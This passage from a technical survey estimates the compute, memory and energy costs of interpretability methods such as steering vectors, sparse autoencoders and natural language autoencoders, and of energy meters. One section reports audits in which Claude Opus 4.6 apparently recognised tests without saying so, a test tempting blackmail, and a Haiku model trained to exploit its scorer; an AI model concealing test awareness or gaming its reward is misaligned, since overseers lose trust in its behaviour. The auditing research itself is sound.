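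*Breaking the Ice* (2026) explains that vLLM makes its recording during start-up, by running the model once on dummy input. The recording therefore leaves out any hook that an operator attaches later. Recording again to include the hook takes longer for large models, and also for servers that support many batch sizes, because the engine needs a separate recording for each size.

An operator can change the steering vector without a new recording. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) explains that the operations, input sizes and memory addresses must stay fixed, but that the values at those addresses can change. Before recording, the engine can reserve space for a vector and include one operation in the sequence to add it. Writing new numbers into that space changes the model's behaviour, and writing zeros turns steering off, although the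 GPU still performs the addition. For conditional steering, the software can multiply the vector by 0 or 1, depending on the probe's output.

The cost also depends on where the vector enters the layer. A method that changes the attention proportions has to replace FlashAttention, but one that adds a vector to the attention block's output can keep it.

### Different vectors in one batch

A server often has to steer several users' replies differently in the same batch. Blum and colleagues describe how engines form a new batch for every forward pass, mixing prompt tokens with newly generated ones from different requests. The engines combine these tokens into one table with a row for each token and d columns.

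To match vectors to users, the software can keep a list of vectors and record which one each row needs. The list includes a vector of zeros for users who don't want steering. The GPU still does only d additions per token, and a thousand vectors for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B take up 8 MB.

Software that can apply only one vector at a time has to run a separate pass for each. With 64 users and 64 different vectors, an H100 would have to read the model's weights 64 times to give every user one more token. This would take at least 0.3 seconds, compared with about 5 milliseconds for one shared pass. Sharing a pass saves time even with a few users. In the measurements on Qwen2.5-7B, processing four requests together took 14.75 milliseconds per step, compared with 11.78 for one, so the GPU produced 3.2 times as many tokens per second.

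Steering can also reduce the benefit of caching a long opening shared by many requests. If an operator steers the tokens in that opening, each vector needs its own copy of the keys and values above the steered layer. For a 1,000-token opening and a vector added after layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, each copy uses 66 MB, five times as much as the cache for a 100-token instruction. Steering only the tokens after the opening avoids these extra copies but may weaken the effect.

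### Averaging activations

The least compute-intensive way to get a steering vector is to average the model's activations over each of two contrasting sets of texts and subtract one average from the other. With 1,000 pairs and 100 tokens per text, the model processes 200,000 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, this takes 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP, or about 8 seconds on an H100 at Meta's training speed. This method needs hardly more memory than running the model normally.

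This set-up takes as much computation as processing a 100-token instruction 2,000 times. If the server caches the instruction, the vector saves only 5.2 × 10^7 FLOP per generated token, so the model must generate about 61 million tokens before the savings equal the computation used for set-up.

Writing contrasting pairs by hand can take longer than running the model on them. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, build the pairs automatically from any set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Their most targeted version works as follows:

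1. The model answers the training questions, and the software keeps those it got wrong.
2. For each of these, the software writes one text with the question and the correct answer, and another with the question and the model's own wrong answer.
3. It runs the model on both sets of texts and subtracts the average activations at the last token.
4. It tries different layers and strengths on a second set of questions and keeps the best combination.

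For a benchmark of 4,000 questions and models with 7 to 8 billion weights, one run took 103 seconds on average. Cui and Chen describe this as the time for the entire procedure, but it probably doesn't include their full search over about 250 combinations of layer and strength. If each of the 800 validation questions had 100 tokens, testing every combination would take an H100 about 13 minutes, even at Meta's training speed. Using their recommended defaults, a middle layer and a strength of about 1, would avoid the search.

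The finished vector takes up less than 10 kB, while Cui and Chen put a LoRA-type adapter for a model of the same size at around 50 MB. An operator can therefore store thousands of vectors for different behaviours. The method improved results on tests of bias, morality and truthfulness, but not consistently on tests of knowledge or reasoning, so these vectors can't replace every kind of training.

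### Training a vector

Training can find vectors that averaging misses, but it takes far more computation. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added a separate vector to each layer and trained the vectors with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, keeping the model's weights frozen. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the training changed the vectors to make correct ones more likely. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's score on the MATH test rose from 32.5% to 50.8%, compared with 52.4% when they trained all the weights.

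The vectors for this model have 131,072 values, which Sinii and colleagues give as about 0.0016% of the number of weights, N. But training the vectors instead of all the weights saves only about a quarter of the computation, reducing it from 8N to 6N FLOP per token. Generating a solution takes 2N, running the model on it again takes 2N, and passing gradients back through the frozen layers takes 2N. Training all the weights takes another 2N to work out how each weight should change.

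Memory use and communication time fall much more. The team's poster, *Think small*, reports that the training algorithm stores 128 kB of data for the vectors and 7.5 GB for the full model, which is one byte per trained value. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two running averages for each value, which would take about 1 MB and 64 GB in 32-bit precision. After each step, the system sends the new values to the software that generates the solutions. This took 0.07 seconds for the vectors and 5.32 seconds for the full model, or 22 seconds and 28 minutes over the whole training run.

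Those times imply about 315 training steps. A follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), used 128 problems per step and 16 solutions to each. If the solutions averaged 1,000 tokens, 315 such steps would take 3.1 × 10^19 FLOP for an 8B model, or at least 22 hours on one H100. The real time would be longer because generating text uses the GPU less efficiently than training does.

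| Way of getting a vector | Text the model processes | Time for a model of 7 to 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging differences | 1,000 pairs, 100 tokens per text | 8 s, estimated |
| Painless Activation Steering | 4,000 questions | 103 s, measured, probably without the full search |
| Reinforcement learning | 645,000 solutions, 1,000 tokens each | At least 22 h, estimated |

An operator can sometimes avoid training steering vectors by reusing those from a related model. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Other transfers were much less effective, and vectors from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruction-tuned version perform worse than it did without steering. Testing a transfer takes far less computation than training new vectors.

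A very short prompt may also provide much of the benefit of steering. When the team trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding that word to the end of each prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

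## When does a reusable map of a model's features repay its cost?

To fit a probe or average a steering vector, a researcher must first name a concept and collect examples of it. To build a feature dictionary, the researcher instead trains a separate network to break activations into thousands of recurring parts, then finds out what each part responds to. The same dictionary can then be used for any number of questions. The usual network is the sparse autoencoder, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe as resource-intensive to train compared with probes and steering vectors.

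### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives a common explanation, called superposition: a layer represents more features than it has entries, so the features' directions have to overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions, as follows:

1. The researcher runs the model over a very large amount of unlabelled text and collects the activation x of every token at one place in the model.
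2. An encoder turns x into M feature strengths, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where M is much larger than the number of entries in x. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activation from the remaining strengths, x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce a loss.
5. Another language model reads texts in which a feature is active and writes a label for it.

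McDougall and colleagues give the basic loss as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the features with non-zero strength, and λ sets the penalty for each one. The function σ keeps a feature's strength only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.

The request in the politeness example has activation (1.5, 1.5). If a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the first two can rebuild this activation exactly, each with strength 1.5, and so can the third alone, with strength 2.1. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.2 with two active features and 0.1 with one, so training favours the third direction. If that direction is active mainly on requests, its label might be "asking for something".

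Once a researcher has found a useful feature, using it takes no more compute than the methods in the previous sections, because one row of the encoder works as a linear probe and one column of the decoder works as a steering vector. Only a search across all M features needs the whole encoder.

### The cost of one dictionary

The encoder has M rows of d entries each, so running it takes 2dM FLOP per token. Training takes about 10dM because it also runs the decoder and computes gradients, which take more computation than the encoder and decoder together. For a dictionary of 16,384 features on one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, running the encoder takes 2.7 × 10^8 FLOP per token and training takes 1.3 × 10^9. The model's forward pass takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so even training the dictionary adds only about 1% to the compute used to produce the activations.

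The map takes a lot of compute because of the amount of text processed. The estimates below assume 4 billion tokens, and a labelling model with 8 billion weights that processes 4,000 tokens per feature. Times are calculated from the speed Meta reached in training.

| Step | 16,384 features | 262,144 features |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | 392 H100-hours | 392 H100-hours |
| Training the dictionary | 4 H100-hours | 60 H100-hours |
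| Labelling the features | 0.7 H100-hours | 12 H100-hours |

Saving the activations instead of using them immediately would take 66 TB.

Training becomes the largest part of the compute when a team wants a full set of dictionaries. One forward pass produces activations for every layer, so the team can use the same 392 hours of forward passes for any number of dictionaries, but it has to train each one. Suppose it wants both sizes, at two levels of sparsity, for three places in each of the 80 layers. Training those 960 dictionaries takes 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP per token, as much as 78 forward passes, and the total, including labels, is about 37,000 H100-hours. *Group-SAE* (2024) reduces the training compute by training dictionaries for groups of layers instead of for each layer.

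### Google DeepMind's public dictionaries

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released dictionaries for every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 models and for some layers of the 27-billion-weight model. They did so because the cost of training a comprehensive set limited research outside industry. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that the project used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. That is about 7,500 times the 3 TB in the study described earlier.

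According to a summary site, *Gemma Scope* contains more than 400 dictionaries and 30 million features, and took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. The site is a weak source, but its compute figure agrees with DeepMind's, which is 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and 20% of that is 6 × 10^22. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and 15% of that is also 6 × 10^22. At Meta's speed, an H100 would need about 44,000 hours to do this much computation, close to the estimate above for a full set on Llama 3.1 70B.

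The successor covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. McDougall and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders at three places in every layer, with two widths and two levels of sparsity. Across the five models' 188 layers, that makes 2,256 dictionaries for the base models and the same number for the instruction-tuned versions. They also trained transcoders, which predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, and additional widths at four layers of each model, bringing the total to roughly 9,000 dictionaries. The dictionaries trained at every layer of the base 27B model together hold about a trillion values, nearly 40 times as many as the model itself.

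The team saved some compute on the instruction-tuned models by starting from the finished base dictionaries and training them further on chat data. Dictionaries that span several layers need more compute, because the straightforward computation grows with the square of the number of layers. Software that skips inactive features made this growth roughly linear, and starting from single-layer dictionaries shortened training. Even so, only the two smallest models got transcoders that span all their layers.

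### Labels

Without labels, a dictionary is only a list of directions, and people could not label millions of them by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open pipeline in which language models write the labels and test them. McDougall and colleagues use a similar test. They show a model texts in which a feature is active and texts in which it isn't, and ask it to explain the feature. They then give the model that explanation and a shuffled list of texts, and it has to pick out the ones that activate the feature. Features that are active less often tended to score better.

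A good score shows that the label predicts when the feature is active, but not that the model uses the feature or that the feature reflects anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that a dictionary can get good scores on a network that has learned nothing. McDougall and colleagues say that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality. As with neuron descriptions, a researcher still has to test a promising feature before relying on it.

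Labelling also lags behind training. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing model internals, has pages for more than 64 million Gemma 3 features. That is about a tenth of the number in the all-layer sparse autoencoders alone, though many of the rest are probably near-copies of features in neighbouring layers or in autoencoders of different widths.

### The break-even point

Let C be the one-time cost of a shared tool, n the number of questions people use it for, and s the average amount it saves on each. The tool pays for itself when

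C/n < s

Suppose a research group keeps needing detectors for new concepts in Llama 3.1 70B. Without a dictionary, it fits a probe for each concept, using 1,000 new texts of 500 tokens and an 8B model to label them, which takes 7.9 × 10^16 FLOP. With a dictionary, it searches the feature labels, picks a feature, and tests it on 100 texts, which takes a tenth as much. This saves 7.1 × 10^16 FLOP per detector. Building the 16,384-feature dictionary for one layer takes 5.7 × 10^20 FLOP, so the group would need about 8,100 detectors before it saved any compute. With the full set of 960 dictionaries, it would need about 750,000.

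These numbers hold only if every search finds a working feature. If only a fraction p of searches succeed and the group has to fit probes for the rest, the average saving per question is pF − t, where F is the compute needed to fit a probe and t the compute needed to test a feature. With p at one half, the break-even point rises to about 18,000 questions. At one in ten or lower, the dictionary never breaks even, because the failed tests use at least as much compute as the successful ones save.

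The dictionary compares less favorably if the group can reuse its texts. If the group has already saved activations for 1,000 texts, a new probe needs compute only for the labels, which take 8 × 10^15 FLOP. Testing a feature on 100 new texts takes about the same amount of compute.

The case for a dictionary is much stronger when the cost of people's time is included. If a concept is too subtle for a model to label, a person needs almost 17 hours to label 1,000 texts at a minute each, but under two hours to label the 100 needed with a dictionary. At $20 an hour for labelling, that saves about $300 per question. The single-layer dictionary costs about $1,200 at $3 per H100-hour, so it would pay for itself after about four questions.

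For most researchers C is close to zero, because someone else has already trained the dictionary. McDougall and colleagues published their dictionaries under a licence that allows anyone to reuse them. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* used them to study how fine-tuning changes a model, and Google DeepMind (2025) credits the first release with enabling research on hallucination and on hidden knowledge in models. A single question is enough to justify downloading a dictionary. Whether the original training was worth the electricity depends on all the questions that people use the dictionaries to study.

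A dictionary applies to only one place in one model, so a team that deploys a model with no existing dictionary must train one from scratch. The team may have to train another when the next version of the model comes out, although starting from the old dictionary, as McDougall and colleagues did for the instruction-tuned models, should take less compute.

### Concepts a researcher can already name

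The calculation assumes that a feature works as well as a probe, which critics doubt. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, simple supervised methods did better than sparse autoencoders. This isn't too surprising, because a probe is trained to find the direction that best separates polite from rude text, whereas a dictionary's features are the ones that best rebuild ordinary text, and politeness may be spread over several of them or missing. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that dictionaries miss features that wider ones capture, and they list as an open problem how sparse autoencoders compare with simple baselines on practical tasks.

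Dictionaries can still help with known concepts. The activation-monitoring study described earlier recommended probes built on a dictionary's features when compute at run time is limited. But training a new dictionary to detect a concept is a poor use of compute if someone can name the concept and find a few hundred examples of it.

### Using the model's own neurons

The 2026 conference paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* concludes that a model's own feed-forward neurons, which need no extra training, describe its computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Researchers had mostly passed over these neurons because they seemed to mix unrelated meanings. The paper traces which neurons cause a particular output by passing gradients back through the model. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.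 In questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons represented the individual steps, and steering them changed the answer.

This removes the compute needed for training but not for labelling. One layer of Llama 3.1 70B has 28,672 neurons. Running the model on 50,000 texts of 1,024 tokens to find where each neuron is active, then labelling all the neurons at 4,000 tokens each, would take about 6 H100-hours, compared with almost 400 for the small dictionary. The break-even point would fall from 8,100 questions to about 130. Researchers can also share this work. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists a November 2026 release with 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations.

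Researchers still dispute whether the labels can be trusted. Nick Cammarata, who also audited Qwen3-32B, could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023. He has since re-examined the model and now says about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considers Cammarata's definition of a single meaning too loose. Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the older view that many neurons have several distinct meanings, and separates them through repeated rounds of explaining and checking. If most neurons need that treatment, labelling will require several times the estimate above.

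It now seems sensible to try neurons first when tracing a known behaviour, because a failed attempt uses so little compute. There is little evidence that they can replace dictionaries more generally.

### Natural language autoencoders

The best case for an expensive tool is that it finds something nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, aim at this directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of features with ordinary text. They make two copies of the model under study and train both, leaving the original unchanged:

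1. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description, without seeing the activation, and produces a reconstruction.
3. The loss is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and some early runs ended in garbled text, so the team first trains both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this step the pair explains 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 60% and 80%.

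For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. By the method used above, training a 16,384-feature dictionary for one layer of the same model would take about 150 GPU-hours. Once trained, the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which takes 2.7 × 10^13 FLOP, around 150,000 times as much as running the dictionary's encoder. Explaining every token of a 1,500-token text means generating 750,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

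The team auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release used the method. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The method's descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model switched to it, and in one case before the message contained any obvious hint. The team then suspected faulty training data and found examples with the question translated into English but the answer left untranslated. It is hard to see what probe the team would have trained to find this problem.

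The team also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each reply and flagged the reply if any description referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 tests, they flagged more than 5% of replies, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness. Sampling only 50 tokens saves compute but loses information. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, because the sample mostly missed the relevant passage.

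A more controlled comparison used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that scores its answers. AI agents had to find the root cause of the model's odd habits. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find it without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The sparse autoencoder's dictionary had a feature for putting chocolate in recipes, one of the habits, but none for the idea that connected the habits.

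This is the clearest example of a tool that takes more compute finding what a less demanding one missed, though it has some weaknesses. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model and so already contained the relevant knowledge, whereas the dictionary had to learn everything from generic text. A verbalizer trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not their common cause. When the agents could search only the pretraining data, a plain text search often found the answer almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder did help agents that could search all the training data, because they tended to look in the later stages of training, which didn't contain the answer.

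The descriptions also contain many false claims, such as naming a source that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs over neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to suggest explanations and check those explanations with other methods, which adds to the compute each finding requires. They also tested training a model to answer questions about activations by first teaching it to reproduce the tokens just before the activation. This took less compute than starting from a verbalizer and often worked about as well.

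The break-even rule is hard to apply to discoveries like the faulty translations, because nobody was looking for them and so there is no less compute-intensive method to compare against. A developer has to judge whether finding such faults before release justifies the compute needed for training, which for a frontier model is probably far more than the 576 GPU-hours for Gemma 3 27B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the compute and time may be prohibitive at that scale, although Anthropic did train a natural language autoencoder for Opus 4.6. Outsiders can skip the training for some models, because Neuronpedia has published 8-bit verbalizers for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The larger one takes up about 70 GB, so an H100 needs at least 10 seconds to write one description, and about nine minutes to describe 50 tokens sampled from a single reply one at a time.

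## How is the energy use of these methods measured?

Researchers who probe and steer models usually report seconds, FLOPs, bytes or GPU-hours. To convert any of these into energy, they need to know how much power the hardware drew and for how long. If a meter records the power P_t at regular intervals of length Δt, the energy is the sum

E = Σ P_t · Δt

A GPU that draws 300 watts for 10 seconds and 100 watts for the next 10 uses 4,000 joules, or 1.1 watt-hours.

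Energy per token is the total energy used divided by the number of tokens generated. Energy per completed task is the total energy, including that used in failed attempts, divided by the number of successful tasks. Suppose the task is to reply politely, and a model uses 50 Wh to answer 100 requests, 80 of them politely. It uses 0.63 Wh per polite reply. If steering raises the total to 51 Wh and the number of polite replies to 85, the energy per polite reply falls to 0.60 Wh, although the energy per request rises from 0.50 to 0.51 Wh.

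Monitors that stop requests also waste energy when they stop the wrong ones. *AgentStop* (2026) describes a classifier that ends an AI agent's run early if the run seems likely to fail. It counts as wasted the energy used by all failed runs, including those the classifier stopped, by runs that would have succeeded without the classifier, and by the classifier itself. The same measure would work for a probe that blocks harmful requests.

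### What each instrument covers

A basic wall meter costs less than €10 and plugs in between the socket and the computer. It measures all the power the machine draws, including losses in the power supply, but can't show which component used it. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) lists the data-centre equivalents: controllers that monitor one server, power units that monitor a rack, and the building's main meter. Meters further from the chip give a more complete total but make it harder to assign energy to a component or job.

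Nvidia's GPUs have built-in sensors, which software reads through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML). *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses two NVML readings, the power averaged over a second and a running total of energy in millijoules. A researcher reads the running total before and after a run. It is better for short runs, because a one-second average mixes periods when the GPU is working with periods when it is waiting.

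NVML readings can differ greatly from those of a wall meter. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) cites an earlier comparison in which the error reached 73%. The wall meter in that comparison measured the entire computer, so some of the difference probably came from components that NVML doesn't cover.

Intel processors provide power estimates through an interface called RAPL (running average power limit), which can also cover main memory. CodeCarbon, a widely used Python library, combines the GPU and processor readings and adds an estimate for memory based on its size. By default, CodeCarbon samples power every 15 seconds, so a 20-second run would get only one or two regular samples. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) used the default settings, while *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* (2026) used one-second intervals.

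A separate correction, power usage effectiveness (PUE), accounts for the data centre's cooling and power conversion. PUE is the building's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* set PUE to 1.0, which leaves out this overhead. This doesn't affect a percentage comparison on one server, but it makes the absolute figures too low.

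Zeus is another software library for measuring GPU energy. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ML.ENERGY benchmark uses Zeus to test models under realistic serving conditions. MIT Technology Review doubled the benchmark's results in its coverage to allow for cooling, other computation and other demands.

| Instrument | Includes | Misses |
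|---|---|---|
| Wall meter | The whole computer, including idle power and power-supply losses | Building cooling, other servers |
| NVML | The GPU and its circuitry, including idle power during the run | Processor, main memory, power supply, cooling |
| RAPL | Processor and often main memory | GPU and everything else |
| CodeCarbon | GPU and processor readings, with an estimate for memory | Power-supply losses, fans, and cooling unless the user sets a PUE |
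| Zeus, as ML.ENERGY uses it | GPU energy | Other components, unless the user adds an estimate |

None of these instruments can separate the energy use of users who share a GPU. If a server steers one reply in a batch of 64, NVML gives a single total for the batch. *Prompt engineering and its implications on the energy consumption* (2025) lists parallel jobs and shared clusters among the reasons energy is hard to measure. An operator can divide the total by the number of tokens, but has to compare whole batches with and without steering to find out how much energy it adds.

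### Checking CodeCarbon against a wall meter

*Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) tested two common ways of estimating energy use against a wall meter. Fischer plugged a workstation with an Intel i9-13900K processor and an Nvidia RTX 4090 into the meter, photographed its display, and used software to read the numbers. He ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models, the largest with about 23 billion weights, for 15 minutes each, repeating every test three times.

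The first estimate multiplied running time by a fixed GPU power of 300 watts. It ranged from 40% too low to 40% too high. The second, from CodeCarbon, tracked the differences between models better but was consistently 20% to 30% too low.

Part of the static error comes from the assumed power. Fischer took the 300 watts from an online calculator, whereas *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) lists the RTX 4090 at 450 watts. The whole workstation drew as much as 534 watts while running one of the largest language models. CodeCarbon's error probably comes largely from power it isn't designed to measure, such as losses in the power supply.

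These errors matter less when a researcher compares two methods on the same machine. If CodeCarbon reads 25% too low for both, the errors cancel and the percentage saving is correct. But if both methods use 100 Wh and it reads 20% too low for one and 30% too low for the other, they will appear to use 80 and 70 Wh, a false saving of 12.5%. A claimed saving of 3% therefore needs evidence that the percentage error is nearly the same for both methods.

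The error is most likely to change when a method moves work between the GPU and the CPU. Fischer found much larger errors when image classifiers ran only on the CPU. In the most extreme case, CodeCarbon's error for 1,000 images was 5,225 joules on the CPU and 12 joules on the GPU. This is a problem for probing because some tools copy activations to main memory or convert them to vocabulary scores on the CPU. CodeCarbon's estimates could make these tools look more efficient than they are.

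Fischer tested only one computer, so the 20% to 30% range may not apply to a server with eight GPUs and isn't reliable as a general correction factor.

### Why other measures can mislead

Energy use is proportional to running time only if average power stays the same. *ActTune* (2026) tested models that control robots and adjusted the GPU's operating settings to save power. This reduced energy use by 26.4% but made the model 7.8% slower, so average power must have fallen by about 32%. Someone who compared only running times would have concluded that the change made the model less efficient.

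Lower precision can also increase energy use. In the same study, reducing a robot model to 4 bits raised energy per successful task by 27.7% until the team also optimised the software and GPU settings. With all the changes together, energy per successful task fell by 56.9%. A researcher who switches to a 4-bit model to run it on less hardware can't assume that this also saves energy.

FLOP counts omit the energy needed to move data and start operations. In *Dissecting Transformers*, Jain, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured the energy use of each part of 15 models. A part often finishes in 10 to 100 microseconds, but the GPU's power reading updates only every 20 to 50 milliseconds. The team therefore used hooks to save the activations entering each part, ran that part alone on them up to 10,000 times in a row, and divided the total energy by the number of runs. For most of the models, the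 energy of the parts added up to more than 90% of the energy measured for the whole model.

Attention blocks used more energy per FLOP than the other parts. Normalisation steps used more energy in 16-bit precision than in 32-bit, because the software converted the values to 32 bits and back. Jain and colleagues conclude that each part uses a fixed amount of energy plus an amount that depends on its FLOPs.

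The fixed amount matters most for steering, because steering needs so few FLOPs. If adding one vector keeps an H100 busy for 10 microseconds at 700 watts, it uses 7 millijoules. Generating a token with Llama 3.1 8B takes at least 4.8 milliseconds, or about 3.4 joules at the same power. Steering would then use only 0.2% of the energy, though this is several thousand times its share of the FLOPs.

Memory use is an even weaker guide to energy use. A GPU powers all its memory whether or not it is full, so storing another 500 MB of activations may hardly change its power draw. Reading those activations repeatedly would use more energy, but peak memory doesn't show how often the GPU reads them. Memory affects energy most when a method no longer fits in the available memory and the operator has to add another GPU.

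Token counts can also be a poor guide to energy use. *Compression Method Matters* (2026) describes 600 trials with a small language model in which shortening the prompts reduced the number of tokens by 17.4% but the energy by only 4.8%. Energy per token rose by 15.6%, so that measure alone would have suggested that energy use had increased. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* compares token-based estimates with CodeCarbon's readings for Llama 3.1 8B and finds an average error of about 40%. If CodeCarbon's readings were too low, the true error could be larger or smaller.

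*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calculates what a model saves by ending its reasoning early, assuming perfect reuse of the KV cache. The paper likewise acknowledges that showing a reduction in energy would require tests on deployed systems.

### The Stevens running times as energy

Desai and colleagues didn't report power for the 500-token runs described earlier, which took 833 seconds with the baseline and 20 with their own system. Their RTX A6000 cards have a rated power of 300 watts each, which gives an upper estimate for four cards:

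4 × 300 W × 833 s = 999,600 J = 278 Wh

4 × 300 W × 20 s = 24,000 J = 6.7 Wh

These figures cover only the GPUs and, like the timings, exclude model loading. The energy ratio equals the time ratio of about 42 only because the calculation assumes the same number of GPUs and the same power for both systems.

The baseline may have run on only one GPU, though. In that case, it would have used at most 69 Wh, and the energy ratio at rated power would be about 10.

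The energy ratio also depends on how much power the cards actually drew. If the baseline averaged 250 watts per card on four cards and the new system averaged 150, the energies would be 231 and 3.3 Wh, a ratio of 69. If the averages were swapped, the ratio would be 25. Both systems probably drew well under 300 watts per card, because the GPUs seem to have spent much of their time waiting. The new system almost certainly saved a lot of energy, but we can't tell from its running times whether it used a tenth or a fortieth as much as the baseline.

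### Google's figure for one prompt

Elsworth and colleagues, who work at Google, give an idea of how much energy a large service uses. In May 2025 the median text prompt to the Gemini app took 0.24 Wh, or 864 joules. The figure includes more than the chips that run the model:

| Part of the system | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| Active AI chips | 0.14 Wh |
| Processors and main memory | 0.06 Wh |
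| Idle machines in reserve | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh |

Google measured power at the machines' power supplies, added the data centre's overhead, and divided the total by the number of prompts over a day or longer. The total includes smaller models that classify prompts or decide which model should answer. It excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the networks outside Google's data centres.

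Counting only the active chips in the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt gives 0.10 Wh. The choice of which equipment and data centres to count therefore changes the result by a factor of 2.4. Results can differ even more between benchmarks. Elsworth and colleagues cite two measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, one equivalent to about 1.7 Wh per prompt and the other to 0.28 Wh. They expect the measured energy per prompt to be higher when a benchmark runs one request at a time, because much of the hardware's capacity is unused.

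To get its median of 0.24 Wh per prompt, Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models by that average, and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. The figure is therefore not a median of energy measurements for individual prompts, and it gives little information about the most demanding requests. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, from Microsoft, estimates a similar median of 0.31 Wh for large models in efficient deployments but projects that long reasoning and agent tasks will take more than ten times as much.

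The figure may also be out of date, since Google reports that energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in the preceding year.

At rated power, the Stevens system used 28 times as much energy for 500 tokens as the median Gemini prompt. This doesn't show that the logit lens itself uses a lot of energy, because Desai and colleagues dedicated four GPUs to one text, while Google's chips serve many users at once. Even ordinary generation can be inefficient in a research setting. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) measured the energy Llama 3.1 8B used to reply to a "thank you" message, running in 32-bit precision on one H100. The average reply took 0.245 Wh, as much as the median Gemini prompt, although the model was small and the task trivial.

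Google's breakdown also allows a rough estimate of steering's overhead. If steering raised the energy use of the active chips by 1%, each prompt would use an extra 0.0014 Wh, or about 5 joules, and a billion prompts would use an extra 1.4 megawatt-hours.

### Has anyone measured probing or steering?

No published study seems to have measured the energy a large language model uses with and without steering or a probe. The closest case is *Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection* (2026), which used AST-T5, a language model for source code, to turn programs into vectors and trained a small neural network on them to find errors. This is close to probing, but the model only produces vectors for the classifier and doesn't generate a reply at the same time.

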